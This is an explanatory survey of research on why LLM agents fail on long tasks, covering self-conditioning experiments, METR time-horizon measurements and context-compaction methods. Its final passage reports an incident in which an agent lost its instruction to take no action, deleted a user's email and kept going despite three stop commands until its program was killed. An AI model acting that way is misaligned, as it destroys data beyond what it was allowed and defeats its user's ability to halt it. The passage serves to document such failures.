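*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, made both points. Lawsen wrote it largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus and, according to The Decoder, later called it a joke full of errors. Its arguments still have to be judged on their merits. Lawsen quoted a model that had stopped partway through the moves "to avoid making this too long", and argued that the graders had counted a choice about length as a failure of reasoning. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

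In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and answered the other objections. The collapse at seven or eight disks happens far below the output limit, as Lawsen also acknowledges in a corrected version. With eight disks, the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would leave an incomplete list of moves, but it wouldn't explain a wrong move near the start.

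They also checked whether random token choices caused the failures. With randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 solved no eight-disk puzzles. With it on, the model solved 18.2% of them and failed completely only at nine disks.

The finding of a collapse therefore still holds despite the criticism, for the models of early 2025 working without tools. The 11-move River Crossing puzzle is solvable and short, so output limits did not cause those failures. The conclusion that reasoning models face "fundamental" barriers is less well supported. As Lawsen noted, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi while River Crossing requires a search. The River Crossing failures may also reflect how rarely that puzzle appears in training data, as Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest.

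Requiring a list of moves as the answer may have made the Hanoi test harder than it appears. Lawsen says in the revised comment that on large puzzles the models went straight to the list without writing down the position after each move. A model that does this has to work out where every disk is from all the earlier moves, which is the kind of tracking that written steps are supposed to make easier. The models' failure even when the prompt included the algorithm fits this explanation, because a rule for the next move helps only if the model has the position right.

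Another dispute was whether to test models without tools. The Decoder quoted the researcher Lawrence Chan, who asked why anyone should do so when even ordinary chatbots can run code. Shojaee and colleagues replied that software has long been able to solve these puzzles, and that they wanted to measure the model's own reasoning. Both positions make sense for engineering, since an agent should write a program to move 15 disks, but nobody can write one for every chain of decisions in a database migration.

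### Adding numbers from a dictionary

A model that follows a correct plan for dozens of moves and then slips may have trouble carrying out the plan rather than finding it. Sinha and colleagues, whose horizon formula was discussed with the first agents, designed a test of execution alone, which gives the model all the knowledge it needs and the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. The plan is the one or more words the model receives in each turn. It looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "river" is 41 and "table" is −17, and the model receives them in successive turns, the correct answers are 41 and then 24.

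In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones in the same family, even though the task needs no additional knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step. This may be because a larger model does the same calculation through several internal routes, so an error in one matters less. However, taking a majority vote over several answers from a smaller model didn't give the same gain.

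### Length or earlier mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns fell as a run went on. Either the growing context or the model's own earlier mistakes made each turn harder. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so carrying a wrong total forward didn't count as a new mistake.

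With a completely correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone must have caused that drop. Adding more errors to the history lowered accuracy further, although the history's format and approximate length stayed the same. This is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors after seeing its own earlier errors.

Model size affected the two problems differently. With a correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest this happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. The same ability lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt.

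When Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, writing a long chain of thought before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons but didn't test which matters more. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation, and the test harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Ordinary models were still affected by earlier errors when asked to reason step by step or to check the previous total first. The checking itself produced errors and used up the context window.

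The experiment can't show how often self-conditioning causes failures in real work. Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs from three other benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat an action simply because the task is too hard for it, and nobody altered the history in those runs to test which explanation was right.

### Thousands of steps in one answer

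In the last experiment, a model received a whole list of words at once and had to give the final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list on which it was right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words when it had to answer directly, and none of the models tested that way got beyond six. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column applies the horizon formula in reverse to find the error rate per step that would give each result:

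| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning | under 4 | above 1 in 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | below 1 in 450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |

By this measure, GPT-5's step accuracy was 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 99.81%, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long. The table, from September 2025, predates the leading models of late 2026.

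DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so the difference between their rows comes from training and written reasoning, not architecture. Long sums are a fairly easy test, because in theory a transformer could do the additions in parallel and sum a whole list in one pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, where each product depends on the one before. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. With it, they could multiply many more.

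### MD5 in 196 tool calls

A running total is a single number, and a model that gets it wrong has only one thing to correct. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, gave a model more to keep track of. They had it compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a 32-character fingerprint, or digest. MD5 keeps four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of 32 bits each and updates them in 64 rounds. In each round the model called three tools, which did the arithmetic exactly. It then had to move the results into their new places:

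$$(a,b,c,d)\leftarrow(d,\,b',\,b,\,c)$$

where $b'$ is the number the last tool returned. With two calls at the start and two at the end, the whole job takes 196 calls. One wrong digit anywhere gives a completely different digest, and the inputs were unusual enough that the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses about 5.5 billion of its weights for each token. On one hosting service it produced 34 digests, 21 of them correct. Pai and Xian report this as 62%, but another 71 runs on the same service ended without a digest. Some were development runs that they had stopped, and in others the model looped or gave up, so the real success rate is between 20% and 62%. By the horizon formula, those rates correspond to step accuracies of 99.2% and 99.8%.

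Most of the wrong digests came from errors in the model's own bookkeeping, especially moving the four numbers to the wrong places. In seven long runs it skipped rounds 40 to 47, which doesn't look like a random slip. Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which did the arithmetic three times and took the majority answer. Together, the two copies could still compute a full digest, though the bookkeeping was still weaker than the arithmetic.

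The most important condition was whether the harness returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, runs on the same input failed. Moving the reasoning into the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. On another hosting service, the same model never produced a correct digest. An engineer who saw only those runs might have blamed the model for a fault in the surrounding software.

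This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose models did well with their earlier reasoning deleted, but the tasks differ. In the dictionary test, the latest answer contains everything the model needs for the next step. In MD5, the model also needs the current round and the current role of each number, and it may have written these down only in its reasoning.

### What fails first in a long routine

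A single score for each run can hide which ability failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. The model had to number each record, copy its code, add two integers and report whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored each of these four tasks separately, in 20 runs on each of two computers.

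The numbering never failed in 16,000 steps, and errors in simple copying and adding stayed under 1% of steps. The model got worse at recognising duplicates in the second half of the run, where the chance of a first error rose from about 0.2% to 1.1% per step. Codes that had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier were no harder to recognise late in the run than early on. The additional errors came from codes 150 or more records back and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. The model therefore failed to use a fact in its context window at under 25,000 tokens.

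Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The numbering now failed in all 40 runs, while copying and adding hardly changed. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognise duplicates but also made the numbering fail in every run. Extra context can therefore improve one part of a job and worsen another, and a total score might show only the improvement.

Serval also replaced one count in the model's history with a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because each new step is correct and only the starting point is wrong. When every message began with the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. The same reminder prevented errors when the irrelevant text appeared before every record. Without the reminder, 15 of 20 runs went wrong, and with neutral text of the same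 length in its place, 19 did. However, Serval's program supplied the correct count, and a real harness can do this only for facts it can compute or store reliably. The results also come from one small model on one artificial task.

### The compounding-error argument after these tests

These experiments confirm LeCun's starting point that a model can be almost perfect at one step and still fail at a long series of them, and that an uncorrected error can last to the end of the run. Models without written reasoning did even worse than the formula predicted. Razied's explanation, that a model drifts further once its context contains mistakes, also fits the results with altered histories well.

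These results contradict the claim that this limit follows from writing one token at a time, because DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b all write that way. Reinforcement learning taught such models to check their work, and in the Qwen3 tests, thinking removed the effect of earlier errors. LeCun was right that training can't be expected to bring the error rate to zero, but an agent only needs a rate low enough for the length of its task. GPT-5's equivalent rate was less than 1/500 of the rate for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly.

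A theorem published in February 2026 tries to restore the general limit. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* defines a model's decision advantage $\rho$ as the probability it gives to the correct conclusion minus the probability it gives to the opposite. The paper assumes that each step shrinks the difference between being on the right track and being on the wrong one by at least a factor $\eta<1$. After $L$ steps,

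$$\rho(L)\le\rho_0\,\eta^{L}$$

With $\eta=0.99$ and an initial advantage of 1, the bound reaches one half after 69 steps, as in the older formula with a step accuracy of 99%, because both multiply by a fixed factor at each step. The paper states that it doesn't derive this shrinking, and it assumes a single path with no backtracking and no outside information to correct the model. Reasoning models do backtrack, and agents get test results. A model can also copy an exact value from its context without losing any of it, as gpt-oss-120b did through 196 calls. The theorem describes what happens if information is lost at every step, but it doesn't establish whether that happens in a given model.

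Adding numbers and copying words are easy steps with one right answer, so the horizons measured in these tests can't be applied directly to software. An agent that could add 2,000 numbers without error might still choose the wrong way to handle a lost connection in the third file of the migration, and its skill at arithmetic wouldn't help it notice the mistake.

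## How long a software task models can finish, measured since 2025

Researchers can measure a model's progress at keeping a running total by counting steps, because each addition takes about the same effort. Software work has no comparable unit, since edits of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Renaming a variable and deciding how to handle a lost connection can each change one line. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

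### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks that a program could score. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Working out a conversion rule from example files and writing a script to apply it took 56 minutes. The longest tasks took up to 30 hours. The calculation has four steps:

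1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour.
2. An agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper, six in later evaluations). Each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

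$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

4. The fitted value $h$ is the 50% horizon, because at $t=h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten to twenty.

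A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Tasks that take people the same time can also require different numbers of tokens, since one eight-hour task may need a short program and another may need hundreds of files. METR excludes work that people could easily divide up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

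METR times people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for the database migration, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to about two and a half hours of work by the company's own engineers.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

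METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The table adds two older models for comparison:

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
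| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 appears in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there were few tasks left that were hard enough to test the model, which makes it difficult to tell strong models apart. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

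METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Because the tasks changed, the increase from 12 hours to a week is less exact than the earlier increases.

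The growth also sped up. Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks:

| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original suite | 207 days, about 7 months |
| 2024 | original suite | about 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | original suite | about 135 days |
| 2024 to January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 3.6 months |
| recent models, November 2026 | suite with longer tasks | about 3.6 months |

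Kwa and colleagues calculated the doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. The next two rows come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The fourth row is the doubling time implied by the post *METR Time Horizons*, which states that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The last row is The Information's figure, as reported by Faisal. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

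### What improved

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps required. That is the same contrast that Sinha and colleagues later measured with sums. Kwa and colleagues attributed the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, a better ability to adapt to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. They based this partly on reading the records of failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1:

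| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeating failed actions, a behaviour for which Auto-GPT was notorious, caused 39% of GPT-4's failures in these samples and 6% of o1's. The drop happened without a new kind of architecture. It fits the evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to notice errors and try something else, though this comparison didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between the models.

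Faulty reasoning caused about a fifth of failures in both models. Reasoning may still have improved, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and its remaining failures came from harder ones. The share of failures caused by giving up too early rose from a quarter to half. Xia and colleagues later found that search agents also gave up too early.

The horizon itself can't separate these causes, because every failed run counts the same.

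### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with task length in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of human work that a task contains. If this hazard rate is $\lambda$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

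$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the length at which success has fallen to $q$ is $t_q=-\ln q/\lambda$. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord found that it fitted METR's early data reasonably well, and took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can spoil the whole.

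The model makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how good the agent is:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

If the hazard were constant, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Other models' 80% horizons are also shorter than a constant hazard predicts. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with a predicted factor of about three. In February 2026, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour, a factor of 14. METR soon lowered the 50% estimate to 12 hours, which still leaves a wide gap.

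GPT-5's two horizons determine its whole logistic curve, with a slope $\beta$ of about 0.8, so the two models can be compared at other lengths:

| Human time | Success with a constant hazard | Success on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and better on long ones. A likely reason, as with the step formula, is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. If the agent had a half-life of 35 minutes on half of the tasks and 22 hours on the other half, it would succeed on 80% of 25-minute tasks and 50% of 137-minute tasks, almost exactly as METR measured. The hazard could therefore be constant within each task but differ between tasks.

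Repeated runs give stronger evidence that the differences lie between tasks. If every attempt at a task near the horizon were like a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result only 3% of the time. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure at this length therefore came from a consistent inability to do particular tasks rather than from random slips. Another attempt might succeed on a task with mixed results, but would probably fail on one that the model had always failed.

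Part of the gap could also come from how the horizons are measured. METR reads both from one fitted curve, whose shape it chose. A few odd failures on very short tasks flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that Grok 4, which also had a large gap between its horizons, had failed tasks of two seconds and two minutes as well as two hours.

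Not every set of tasks clearly distinguishes the two curves. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential decline and METR's logistic to a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper also cautions that METR's method summarises success and doesn't explain how a model solves a problem. Ord's model offers an explanation, but it misses an important part of the pattern when it uses one failure rate per agent.

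### How far to trust the numbers

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The suite used for Opus 4.6 had 19 tasks longer than that. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, so the suite provided little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half.

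The same problem affected the 2025 models, whose horizons fell between one and four hours, a range in which the suite had only about 14 tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the longer ones were cybersecurity contests with published descriptions, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on similar contests. The post doesn't show that any company did this.

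METR responded by adding more and longer tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. Kwa and colleagues argued that the trend is more reliable than any single figure, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon. They also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, which uses different tasks and human time estimates, with a doubling time of only about 70 days. The growth therefore doesn't depend on METR's tasks, though its speed varies with the choice of tasks.

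**Uncertain human times.** In the later suite of 228 tasks, METR had no valid human times for 29% and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis in November with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Opus 4.6 a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

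The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend without changing its slope. Even a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of progress at the recent rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. That bias might matter more, because the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

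Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling on METR's chart represents equal progress. They reanalysed 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that could only rise or stay level, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it.

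The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks of 20 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks of 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fitting, the new curves scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, with most of the gain coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

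This criticism applies mainly to the years when models were passing through that range, and it makes the later rise from 50 minutes to several hours look more substantial by comparison. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, plotted on a suitable scale, almost match METR's original chart. But they warn that tasks longer than 30 hours might contain another flat or steep stretch, which matters for a horizon of a week.

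They also found that repeated runs by the same model on the same task all agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and followed the fitted probabilities. The pattern METR described for GPT-5 therefore holds across models.

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and can be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has since found that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

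So a model's horizon is likely to be longer on these tasks than on ordinary delegated work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that estimates in the style of METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success. But those estimates were extrapolated from a different capability index, so the gap is stronger evidence against extending the trend than against METR's measurements.

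### Work with slow or unclear feedback

Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that agents struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to find the relevant information themselves. This weakness persisted as models became able to finish longer tasks. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

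A larger context window wouldn't necessarily fix such errors. Every step after a poor choice may be logically sound, and the finished program may pass its tests.

METR therefore added tasks that depend more on judgement. In September, it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on conceptual argument and on Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Two months later, METR described Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based that conclusion mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary.

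The November update made the contrast clearer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR's researchers scored new evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The researchers' opinions are less exact than an automatic test, but usefulness to a working researcher is hard to measure any other way.

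Training may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each attempt, but the results of choosing a research direction may take months to appear, and people may disagree about them. Parts of the database migration are also hard to check. The 2,000 tests show immediately whether an edit breaks existing behaviour, but the company may not learn for a year whether the new database layer is easy to maintain.

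## Working around the limits with summaries, notes, tests and votes

The migration's 2,000 tests run outside the model, as do many other methods that help with long jobs. Without changing the model's weights, a harness can search the code, store notes and shorten the history to help with the limited context window. It can also use checks and votes to help with faulty inferences.

### Retrieval and file search

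In the SWE-bench tests of 2023, a keyword search chose the files before the model saw any code. Today's coding agents mostly run their own searches, with commands that list files or find a word. Only the text they open enters the context window, so anything the search misses stays out. Each wrong guess uses a tool call and leaves irrelevant text in the window.

In *StateTape*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how good the resulting context is. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks that each took a program from one version to the next. At 403 points where the agent was about to edit, they compared the evidence in its context with the smallest set sufficient to finish the task. The agent didn't need 73.4% of the tokens it held, and 58.5% of the tokens it needed were missing. A larger window would not have helped, because the evidence averaged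 only 28,600 tokens even after thirty edits.

Most of the unneeded text was code that the agent had read and later changed, leaving the old copy in its history. The missing code was usually one function call away from the edit. In Yu and colleagues' example, an agent rewrites `load_config` so that it can raise a new error. `start_server` calls `load_config` and now has to handle that error, but a search based on the task description misses `start_server` because the description never mentions it.

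StateTape keeps a graph of which functions call which. After every edit, it updates the graph, removes stale copies and fetches the neighbours of the changed code. It raised the share of solved tasks for all six agents tested, on three benchmarks. A call graph still has gaps, and might miss the migration's billing script, which builds its database commands from fragments of text.

### Notes on disk

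An agent can keep notes outside its context window, as Auto-GPT already did in 2023. It can write its plan, decisions and progress to files and reread them when needed. Writing and rereading the notes uses a few thousand tokens, and anything the agent didn't write down is lost when the session ends.

*A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the communications company Infobip work around these limits. The engineers put most of their effort into checking the research and the plan, because a mistake there spreads to everything after it. They then split the work into tasks small enough for one session each. A list records the status of every task and how to check it, a log records what each session did, and the version-control system Git stores the code, so the conversation itself can be discarded. The engineers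 have not measured whether this improves results. In *Surviving the 200k-Token Lobotomy*, one programmer, Schwartz, reports that with a similar set of files and sub-agents, a task went through two compactions without losing a step.

### Compaction

When a session gets too long, the harness can shorten its history. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code first trims old tool results and then, close to the limit, replaces the history with a structured summary. Codex keeps the most recent user messages and compacts the rest.

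Replacing earlier context with a summary, known as compaction, loses detail. *CLIFFCOMPACTION* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a summary is mostly right, the model also tends to rely on it instead of rereading the original file. If the harness later summarises the summary, more detail disappears each time. Compaction also has a hidden cost, because the server can't reuse its stored computation for anything after a change in the prompt. In the models Nguyen and colleagues studied, tokens that the server has to process again cost five to six times as much as reused ones.

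Their method, from September 2026, writes no summaries. When the context reaches a set limit, it applies fixed rules:

- It keeps the standing instructions, the task description and the latest turns in full.
- It cuts the agent's older thoughts to 300 characters each.
- It reduces older tool calls to a name and the main arguments, so that the agent can repeat them.
- It drops older tool results longer than 500 characters.
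- It discards whatever remained from the previous compaction.

Tool calls and their results made up 84% of the tokens in one set of runs, so these rules remove most of the bulk. After two compactions, nothing from the early session survives unless the agent has brought it up again. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, had these results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

| Context limit (tokens) | Method | Tasks solved | Average cost |
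|---|---|---|---|
| none set | full history | 59.2% | $0.40 |
| 32,000 | summaries | 58.4% | $0.24 |
| 32,000 | CliffCompaction | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| 16,000 | summaries | 55.5% | $0.26 |
| 16,000 | CliffCompaction | 61.4% | $0.19 |
| 8,000 | summaries | 43.0% | $0.60 |
| 8,000 | CliffCompaction | 50.0% | $0.25 |

The two-point gain over the full history is within the variation between runs, but the saving of about half the cost is larger than that variation. At 8,000 tokens, the agent with summaries solved the fewest tasks and cost the most, probably because it kept redoing lost work. In another test, an agent sped up programs for graphics chips over sessions of more than a million tokens. Its programs ran 2.23 times as fast as the originals after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400, so it kept improving them even after many compactions.

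### Training something else to compress the history

A vector can hold more information than a token, so a second model might compress the history into fewer positions. Gelvan, Slinko and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents*. They trained an encoder to turn long tool results into a quarter as many vectors as there were tokens. An unchanged Qwen3-8B then read the vectors instead of the text.

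| Task | Original model | Fine-tuned, full text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph, exact answers | 54% | 70% | 67% |
| Finding a described function | 65% | 85% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified, problems solved out of 500 | 19 | 86 | 7 |

Compression worked on single questions but failed when the agent had to take many steps. Gelvan and colleagues found that it corrupted exact strings, for example by inserting an extra folder into a web address. Such an error spoils only one answer on a single question, but in an agent's history it can cause mistakes at every later step. Their training also rewarded the encoder only for helping with the very next action, not for preserving facts needed later. They haven't yet tested which explanation matters more, and the experiment covers only one small model.

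In November, Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, reported better results with ordinary text. They trained a separate model to write summaries after which the original model would continue much as it would have with its full history. Let $a$ be that history, $s$ the summary followed by the last few tokens of the history, and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ a continuation that the model wrote with $a$ in view. For each token they calculated

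$$\Delta_i=\log \pi(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i\mid a,y_{<i})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the token. If the summary makes a token less likely than the full history did, $\Delta_i$ is negative and the summary loses reward. At first this favoured simply copying the end of the history, which predicts the next few words well. Cao and Xie therefore gave more weight to tokens that such a copy predicts badly. The training needs no correct answers and no stronger model as a teacher.

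One experiment gave a model with 1.5 billion weights a list of 64 unrelated multiplications. With its whole history in view, the model got 46.9% right and almost none of the last few. When the harness cut the history every 2,048 tokens and kept only the last 256, the score rose to 74.0%. Summaries from an untrained model gave 72.9%, and those from the trained one gave 82.2%. A rule that simply stated which problems were finished gave 87.5%. The trained summaries recorded finished problems 90% of the time, compared with 52% for the untrained ones.

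The method beat uninterrupted reasoning by ten points on competition mathematics with 128,000 tokens of reasoning. Cao and Xie used small models and didn't test coding agents, whose summaries have to preserve exact file names and instructions.

### Instructions that disappear

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting her old email. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote, as quoted by Willison.

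Yue told the agent three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. to stop, but it carried on. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that she had to end the program on the computer running it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent later replied that she had a right to be upset and said it would save her request as a permanent rule.

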